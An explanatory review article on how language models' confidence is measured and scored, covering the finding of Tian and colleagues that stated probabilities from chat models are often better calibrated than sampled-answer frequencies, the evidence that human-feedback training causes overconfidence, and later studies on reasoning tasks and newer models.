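# Katherine Tian's 2023 finding on asking language models for their confidence, and how it has held up

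## How is a language model's confidence measured, and does human-feedback training damage it?

In May 2023, Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and six colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that when a prompt asks chat models trained on human feedback to write a probability beside their answer, that probability is often a more trustworthy measure of confidence than the models' internal probability for the answer. The result surprised people because a model's initial training fits its internal probabilities directly to data, while a written "90%" is only more text, and human-feedback training rewards text that people like.

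### Three ways to read a confidence

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, since a single answer is just right or wrong. It also depends on the questions, so the same model can be well calibrated on trivia and badly on mathematics.

Checking calibration requires a number for the model's confidence. A language model generates text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can therefore serve as the model's confidence in answer B.

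Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token represents the whole answer. Researchers can instead use the sampled-answer frequency. They ask the model the same question 50 times, group the replies by meaning, and take the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%.

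The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is a probability or a phrase such as "fairly likely" that it writes in its answer. This method takes one run and no access to the model's internals, but the result may not agree with the other two measures. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer fifty times out of fifty and still write "60% sure" beside it.

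### Scoring the match

The standard score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins is usual), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $N$ the total number of answers. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

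$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets 7 right, then gives ten at 60% and gets 6 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 2.50. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 2.40. The Brier score is the combined total of 4.90 divided by twenty answers, or 0.245.

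A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Its confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and the 50% model scores 0.5, the same as chance. The twenty answers above score about 0.55, barely better than chance.

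Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) saw this in practice in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. When they trained a model only to minimise calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy on four-option questions. The Brier score partly reflects this problem because it also penalises weak discrimination, and the 50% model scores 0.25.

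Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for bad calibration. It divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by one number, the temperature, which is fitted on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split. On a two-option question, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 95% into 76%, and the model's preferred option stays the same.

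### The evidence before Tian's paper

By 2022 there was already good evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, can be well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from several collections, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the prompt showed the options with letters, the largest models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it also depended heavily on the question's format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely.

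The same group defined two further measures. For P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, often one of its own, ask whether it is true or false, and read the token probability of "true". This probability was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples improved it. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were right. After training on trivia, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on similar trivia but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but saw no major gains in early experiments and left the idea to revisit later.

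One short section of that paper looks at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The RLHF models appeared very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

Dividing all the logits by the same number, 2.5, adds no information about individual questions. If doing so brings the probabilities back into line with accuracy, the RLHF model's probabilities must already have distinguished the questions it could answer from those it could not, but with the differences exaggerated. This suggests that RLHF sharpens the base model's probabilities while preserving most of the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

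The better-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each of the options A to D, sorted those probabilities into bins, and plotted the accuracy in each bin. It did this for the pre-trained model and again for the model after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. OpenAI described the pre-trained model as highly calibrated, and wrote in the caption of the post-training plot that "post-training hurts calibration significantly."

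GPT-4 had not become less knowledgeable, since the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But the figure is limited evidence about RLHF in particular, because it compares one model before and after all of post-training. OpenAI published no details of its training method, so outsiders could not tell which step caused the harm.

### Why rewarding good answers can spoil the probabilities

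The arithmetic gives reason to expect some harm from human-feedback training. Suppose that answer A is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, and answer B is right 30% of the time. Pre-training scores a model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the model gives A probability $p$, its average loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so pre-training pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the answers.

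If the model instead gets one point for each right answer, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy is then to answer A every time with full confidence, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. Preference training resembles this second scheme because it rewards the preferred answer and doesn't require the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right.

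Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned the first half of this argument into a theorem. A model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no rule of the kind "whenever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its log loss. They assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that pre-training leaves few such easy improvements to be made. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained on rewards or preferences, but it does not rule it out.

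Xiao and colleagues describe a problem they call "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model trained on those preferences may give the favoured reply far more than 70% of the probability that the two share. They say the same thing happens on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one answer whether or not it is right.

### Is the damage general?

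The view that human-feedback training damages a model's calibration is now close to standard. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper from September 2026, states without qualification that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and RLHF hurt calibration. Most of the newer measurements support this, but there are important exceptions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) make the cleanest comparison for multiple choice in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They measured the probabilities that six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families assigned to the answer letters on MMLU. Without chat formatting, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Chat formatting added another 2.7 points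 of ECE, so it cannot be the main cause of the increase. The effect of tuning varied widely, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.080 in the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma model.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on open-ended trivia and mathematics questions, and measured confidence by sampled-answer frequency, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Many post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident. The most telling test compared three models built on Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, and the second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and still uses the log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The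 DPO model was badly calibrated and the other two were better, as the theory predicts.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar sequence in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. On a set of medical exam questions, versions of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO, a form of preference training, and 25.2% after a last round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning also seems to have worsened calibration somewhat, since the base version of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, had an ECE of 9.5% on the same dataset.

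Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has grown in importance since 2023, and its effect is less settled. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it raised the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through such training and trained it further in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. DPO also lowered the ECE, which would look like an improvement on its own, but this was only because accuracy rose, and the AUROC fell to 0.785.

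*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds short factual answers to the list. Their tuned models, including Qwen3, gave far more wrong answers at 95% confidence or above than the matching base models, with or without the chat format. The paper's tables contradict one another on accuracy and error counts, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

The main opposing result comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025). In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, they compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The post-trained versions had better calibration and discrimination at every model size, for both stated confidence and token probability. The choice of model family cannot explain the conflict, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 and found it worse after tuning,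 with the 4-billion-parameter version going from 0.043 to 0.240.

The two groups measured different things, however. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of the answer letter, with no reasoning before it. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, then took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. In a forty-token reply with thirty-nine routine words at 95% each and one answer letter, raising the letter's probability from 50% to 99% moves that average only from 93% to 95%. The average therefore mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. Huang and colleagues average in the same way, but over answers a few words long, so the answer itself mostly determines the result.

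Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose their good calibration on mathematics when they reason before answering, because a model cannot predict what answer a long derivation will reach. If the same happens on MMLU-Pro, reasoning had already worsened the calibration of the base Qwen3 models in Tao's comparison, which left post-training room to improve it. Tao and colleagues also discarded replies that broke the required format. Base models are bad at following formats, so their remaining replies may not be typical.

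The averaging doesn't affect stated confidence, but the studies also differ in which answers the models rated. Tao's models rated only the answer they had given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found stated percentages worse after tuning, had their models rate each of the four options. Three of those are wrong, so a model that gives every option a high percentage scores very poorly.

These differences probably account for most of the conflict, but this is an inference, because neither group scored the same replies both ways. Other work suggests that the answer also depends on the task and on when confidence is measured. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), instruction tuning worsened many measures on multiple choice and improved some on open-ended questions. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a reasoning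 model's calibration depends on whether its confidence is read before, during or after the reasoning, and the pattern differs between training methods. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the common one, that post-training usually makes a model overconfident when it answers briefly and directly and its confidence is read from token probabilities or sampled-answer frequencies. Preference training seems to cause much of this harm.

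### How much a single temperature repairs

Kadavath's fix, which adjusts a single number called the temperature, has held up in part. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to four preference-trained models and tested them on a mix of exam questions that included MMLU. Luo and colleagues did the same for four other models on MMLU alone.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | Source |
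|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.097 | Luo and colleagues |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.086 | Luo and colleagues |
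| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.084 | Luo and colleagues |

The repair removes between a third and three fifths of the error. That is well short of "largely fixed", but the studies may exaggerate the shortfall. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose badly calibrated models, and excluded the official Llama-3.1-8B because it was already decently calibrated. Luo and colleagues averaged over 57 subjects and had few labelled questions per subject for fitting, and small samples alone inflate ECE.

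Rescaling can also give a low ECE to a confidence score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a method similar to temperature scaling, with one extra fitted parameter, cut the ECE of a score based on token probabilities from 0.182 to 0.021. But the raw score's AUROC was 0.599, and the Brier score after rescaling was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every answer 50% confidence.

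All such repairs need questions with known answers, or some substitute for them. Luo and colleagues used a base model's confidence as the substitute, since base models are better calibrated. They fit the temperature so that the chat model's confidence matches the base model's on questions where the two give the same answer. With a small base model, this cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method still requires the chat model's token probabilities. If a commercial service doesn't provide those, a user can sample many answers to the same question, or ask the model how sure it is.

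## What did Tian and colleagues test, and what did they find?

The idea of having a model write down its confidence was a year old when Tian's paper appeared. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI, to do this for its answers to arithmetic questions.

### The precursor: GPT-3 learns to state its confidence

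Lin and colleagues built a training set of about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each came with GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and a confidence for the model to learn, which they set to GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 44% of a certain type of subtraction right, they labeled every question of that type 44%. They then tested the trained model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

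On the questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). This test favors stated confidence, because a model that spreads its probability over forty primes gives each of them a low token probability, even if it is almost certain to name a prime. On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, token probability had the better score, 0.104 against 0.155. Stated confidence did no better there than giving every answer the same fixed confidence, which scored 0.153.

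Lin and colleagues found that putting fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, at least when they averaged over the five most likely confidence tokens instead of taking the one the model would write. They saw this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had information about its own uncertainty, but they still expected pre-trained models to need fine-tuning before they could state well-calibrated probabilities. Their larger aim was honesty, which they defined as a model's ability to communicate everything it represents internally.

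### Five chat models and no extra training

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) dropped the fine-tuning and tested whether a prompt was enough to get calibrated confidence from chat models that had already been through RLHF. When the paper came out at EMNLP in December 2023, Tian was a recent Harvard graduate in computer science and statistics, working on calibration and factuality in Chelsea Finn's lab at Stanford. Tian and Mitchell contributed equally.

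The five models were gpt-3.5-turbo (then the standard ChatGPT model), GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. Each answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Because the models answered in their own words, exact matching would have marked many right answers wrong, so the researchers had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

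The main baseline measured a model's confidence in an answer by how often that answer appeared in ten samples per question. The researchers used samples because many of these models didn't give outsiders access to token probabilities. For the same reason, they adapted P(True), a true-or-false check from Kadavath and colleagues, by replacing the token probability of "true" with the share of "true" replies over several samples.

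With the simplest prompt for stated confidence, the researchers asked the model only for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. With others, they asked for its two or four best guesses and a probability for each, then kept the guess with the highest probability. These prompts were one-stage, because the model gave its answers and probabilities in a single reply. In the two-stage versions, the model first gave only its answer or answers, and the researchers asked for the probabilities in a second message. In one two-stage version, the model also reasoned step by step before answering, a technique called chain of thought.

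In the last group of prompts, the model gave its confidence as a phrase instead of a number, picking from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers then turned each phrase into a number, using either the average value that 123 people had given it in a social media survey or how often answers with that phrase were right on a separate set of questions.

### Results for gpt-3.5-turbo

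The table gives the ECE for each method before any temperature scaling.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-answer frequency | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Sampled true-or-false check | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One stage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One stage, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| One stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Two stages, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
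| Two stages, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Two stages, chain of thought | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrases, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrases, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA, asking for a probability halved the error, and asking for extra guesses added little. On SciQ, asking for one guess lowered the error only from 0.256 to 0.234, while asking for four lowered it to 0.065, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the extra guesses. On TruthfulQA, the extra guesses accounted for three quarters of the improvement.

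Splitting the request into two stages made calibration much worse. With a single guess, the two-stage prompt had an ECE of 0.340 on SciQ, worse than the sampling baseline, and it barely beat the baseline on the other two datasets. Anyone who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that asking models for their confidence doesn't work.

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. The method could also reduce a model's overconfidence simply because four guesses have to share 100%, so the top guess gets a smaller number whether or not the model has compared them.

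The paper's other measures suggest that the extra guesses mostly lowered the model's confidence across the board, without making it much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the ECE of the one-guess prompt from 0.234 to 0.084, most of the reduction achieved by asking for three extra guesses. After scaling, the Brier score was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four. The several-guess prompt is still useful because, unlike temperature scaling, it doesn't need questions with known answers.

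Scaling also shrinks the advantage of stated probabilities over sampling. After scaling, the sampling baseline had a Brier score of 0.142 on TriviaQA and 0.223 on SciQ, against 0.138 and 0.214 for a single stated probability. On these two datasets, the stated probabilities were about as informative as the sampling frequencies, and the main difference was that they were less inflated.

On TruthfulQA, the stated confidences had a clearer lead over sampling. But after temperature scaling, the Brier scores were 0.345 for sampling, 0.322 for stated confidence with one guess and 0.284 with four guesses, all worse than the 0.25 from a constant 50%. Temperature scaling should be able to get close to 0.25 by pulling every confidence towards 50%. It probably fell short because many confidences were exactly 100%, which no temperature can change. Sampling gives 100% whenever all ten samples agree, so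 this problem probably hurts it most.

Chain of thought gave no clear benefit. Its raw ECE was slightly lower than the plain two-stage prompt's on all three datasets, but after temperature scaling it was worse on all three, and the one-stage prompt with no reasoning did better than both. Phrases scored with the survey values were better calibrated than a single stated number on every dataset, but worse than four guesses on SciQ and TruthfulQA. The fitted values did better still, but fitting them required questions with known answers.

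### The other four models

Two prompts are enough to show how far the result carries over. The figures are again raw ECE.

| Model | Dataset | Sampled frequency | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
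| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

GPT-4 shows almost exactly the same pattern as gpt-3.5-turbo, with large gains from one guess on TriviaQA and from four guesses on SciQ. Claude 2 also needed the extra guesses to do better than sampling on SciQ, where its single stated probability did worse.

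According to the abstract, stated confidence often cuts ECE by a relative 50%. The five models and three datasets give fifteen comparisons with sampling. Prompts asking for one guess halved the error in three of these, all on TriviaQA, and beat sampling in twelve. Prompts asking for four guesses halved it in eight and beat sampling in fourteen. In these tests, stated confidence therefore usually had a lower error than sampling, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the prompt.

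Claude 1 was the clearest exception. Its calibration with one guess got worse on SciQ and very slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Four guesses helped on both, but much less than they helped the other models. On TriviaQA, one guess lowered its ECE from 0.074 to 0.049, but its Brier score after scaling rose from 0.117 to 0.160, which suggests that its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

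To measure discrimination, Tian and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence. They then averaged the accuracy of the most confident share as that share grew from almost none of the answers to all of them. On this measure, a random ranking scores the model's overall accuracy, rather than the 0.5 it would score on AUROC.

By this score, Llama-2-70B-Chat did worse when it stated its confidence, even though its ECE improved on every dataset. With one guess, the score fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ. Asking for four guesses recovered a little of the drop on TriviaQA and none on SciQ. Some of the drop could come from less accurate answers, because each prompt produces its own answers and the score depends on both their accuracy and how well the confidence ranks them. A user who wanted to keep only Llama's most reliable answers would still have done better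 with ten samples on these two datasets.

On TruthfulQA, the result was reversed for most of the models. Asking for one stated probability raised GPT-4's score from 0.462 to 0.622, and Llama's from 0.407 to 0.502. This may be because the questions target popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it in all ten samples, which gives the wrong answer a high frequency, but the probability it states can still be low.

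Tian and colleagues also used Llama-2-70B to check the claim that had motivated their work. They compared the probabilities of the base and chat versions and found that calibration and discrimination were generally worse in the chat version, in line with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4. Like OpenAI's comparison, theirs can't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it showed the decline in a model that outsiders could run themselves.

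### How far the numbers can be trusted

The main weakness is the baseline, which estimates how often a model gives an answer from only ten samples. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, it will appear in exactly seven of ten samples only about a quarter of the time. Tian and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried twenty samples with gpt-3.5-turbo, but calibration did not meaningfully improve, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the baseline's poor results.

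The sampling settings matter more for the two Claude models. Tian and colleagues used each closed model's default settings, which for Claude meant sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If one token has 75%, the sampler picks it every time, and the measured confidence is 100%. Claude's frequencies therefore probably overstate the underlying model's confidence. Llama and the GPT models did not have this cut-off.

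Because the baseline was a sampled frequency, the paper also doesn't show whether stated confidence is better calibrated than a token probability read directly from the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave Tian's one-guess prompt to five open models with seven to nine billion parameters and read the token probabilities of the answers directly. Which measure was better calibrated depended on the text before the answer. It changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when they replaced a bare question with Tian's full prompt and kept the answer fixed.

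Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average squared error, but the paper they cite for the measure, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have a gap of 0.2 and the other half have none, the absolute version gives 0.10, the squared version gives 0.02, and the square root of the squared version gives 0.14. Tian and colleagues probably didn't use plain squares, since a value of 0.451 would then need confidence to miss accuracy by roughly 67 points. The tables would fit either a square root taken at the end or ordinary ECE with a mistake in the description. Comparisons between methods inside the paper are fairly safe, but comparing its figures with ECE values from other work is risky.

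All three datasets consist of short factual questions with brief answers, and Tian and colleagues used a language model to judge which answers were right. They said their results might not extend to tasks that depend on reasoning.

They also didn't know why GPT, Claude and Llama models differed so much in their ability to state a confidence, and the companies had published too little about their training for outsiders to find out. They asked how to make calibration less sensitive to the prompt, because one-stage and two-stage prompts had given very different results. They suggested that good calibration on short answers might help with long texts, perhaps by breaking each text into a series of short questions. They asked whether the result would hold for arithmetic and reasoning, where Lin and colleagues had needed either training or dozens of examples to get calibrated confidences from GPT-3.

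## Does asking for confidence work on harder tasks and newer models?

Later studies seem to disagree about how well Tian's result holds up, partly because they test two different claims. The comparative claim is that stated confidence is better calibrated than alternatives such as sampled-answer frequency or token probability. The absolute claim is that stated confidence is well calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If stated confidence has an ECE of 0.20 and sampling has 0.30, the comparative claim is true, but stated confidence still differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

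Tian and colleagues made the comparative claim. A study that only finds models overconfident doesn't contradict it.

### Reasoning tasks in 2023

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) published the first broad test, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, in June 2023, a month after Tian's paper, which they described as concurrent work. Most of their eight datasets required reasoning, such as solving school mathematics problems, working out dates and counting objects. The rest included questions on professional law and business ethics.

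Their plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Most of the confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The table gives each model's average over the eight datasets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

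The absolute claim fails on these tasks. Even GPT-4's confidence was off by 18 points on average and only weakly predicted which answers were right.

The ban on explanations made the errors larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got 28% right with the plain prompt and had an ECE of 0.66. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 80% and ECE fell to 0.10. ECE fell because the model was as confident as before and its accuracy was now closer to its confidence. However, its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

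GPT-4 is an extreme example. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE therefore equaled its error rate, 0.064, which looks excellent even though identical confidences can't help anyone find the 6.4% of answers that are wrong.

### Several guesses against several samples

Xiong and colleagues also tested the comparative claim. On GPT-3.5, they compared the confidence from Tian's several-guess prompt with the agreement among five sampled answers.

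| Dataset | ECE, several guesses | ECE, five samples | AUROC, several guesses | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Date understanding | 0.261 | 0.170 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.140 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.124 | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.178 | 0.187 | 0.652 | 0.730 |

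On average, the several-guess prompt was at least as well calibrated as sampling but worse at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Most of the gap in discrimination comes from GSM8K, where sampling did extremely well. Without that dataset, the average AUROCs are close, at 0.669 for several guesses and 0.681 for sampling, and the several-guess prompt has a clearer lead on ECE, at 0.173 against 0.218.

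It makes sense that sampling does well on mathematics. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation tends to make a different one next time, so its wrong answers vary while its right answers agree. A gap in legal knowledge, like the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA, is more likely to produce the same wrong answer every time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the several-guess prompt, because only the five samples included step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 got just 22.8% of the GSM8K problems right when it had to list guesses, so the two methods' confidence scores were mostly for different answers.

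The calibration result is also less certain than the averages suggest. A second table in the paper's appendix gives the several-guess prompt an ECE of about 0.40 on both GSM8K and date understanding. If that table is right, the prompt's average ECE rises to 0.246, which is worse than sampling's. In both tables, the prompt has lower ECE than sampling on law, ethics and StrategyQA, but not on mathematics.

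Combining stated confidence with sampling worked better than sampling alone. When Xiong and colleagues weighted each of the five samples by the model's stated confidence in it, the average ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.148 and AUROC rose slightly, from 0.730 to 0.745. Part of the improvement in ECE may come simply from finer-grained scores, since agreement among five samples can take only a few values and weighting allows more.

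### Hard tests and easy tests

The best recent evidence on the absolute claim is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

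That gap of nine points is an overall figure, and the results differ greatly between tests. These figures are averages over the 11 models on the four tests with ordinary questions.

| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |

Accuracy varied by 37 points across the four tests, but confidence varied by only 10. The models were therefore overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Any agent whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show it, even without a general bias towards overconfidence.

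Because of this effect, it is risky to judge a model's calibration from one test. A model that gives 88% confidence on every question looks very overconfident on a test where it gets 40% right, perfectly calibrated on one where it gets 88% right, and underconfident on one where it gets 97% right. The effect probably also explains part of the rise in the calibration error Tian measured from TriviaQA to the much harder TruthfulQA. It matters less for the comparative claim, at least when both measures are tested on the same questions.

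Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. In a typical item, they told the model that an American man had lived to at least 25, then asked it to guess his age at death and give its confidence that the guess was within five years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. The researchers made the question harder or easier by changing the margin to 1, 10 or 20 years.

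With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was under 10%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 81%, while the true probability was 92%. The five models that the researchers classed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

Some of that advantage may come from memorization, because the life tables are public. An automated judge found that about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, clearly used specific table values. Only one answer from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, did so. On the 692 questions where Claude's answers showed no sign of memorized tables, its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, a chat model, on a similar set of 706. Memorization therefore probably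 doesn't explain the whole advantage.

The advantage doesn't carry over to every task, though. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42% of the logic puzzles right, but its confidence averaged 81%. In another test, models had to say how confident they were in answers the researchers supplied, about half of which were false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, while o3 averaged 54% and was almost perfectly calibrated.

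### Stated confidence against real token probabilities

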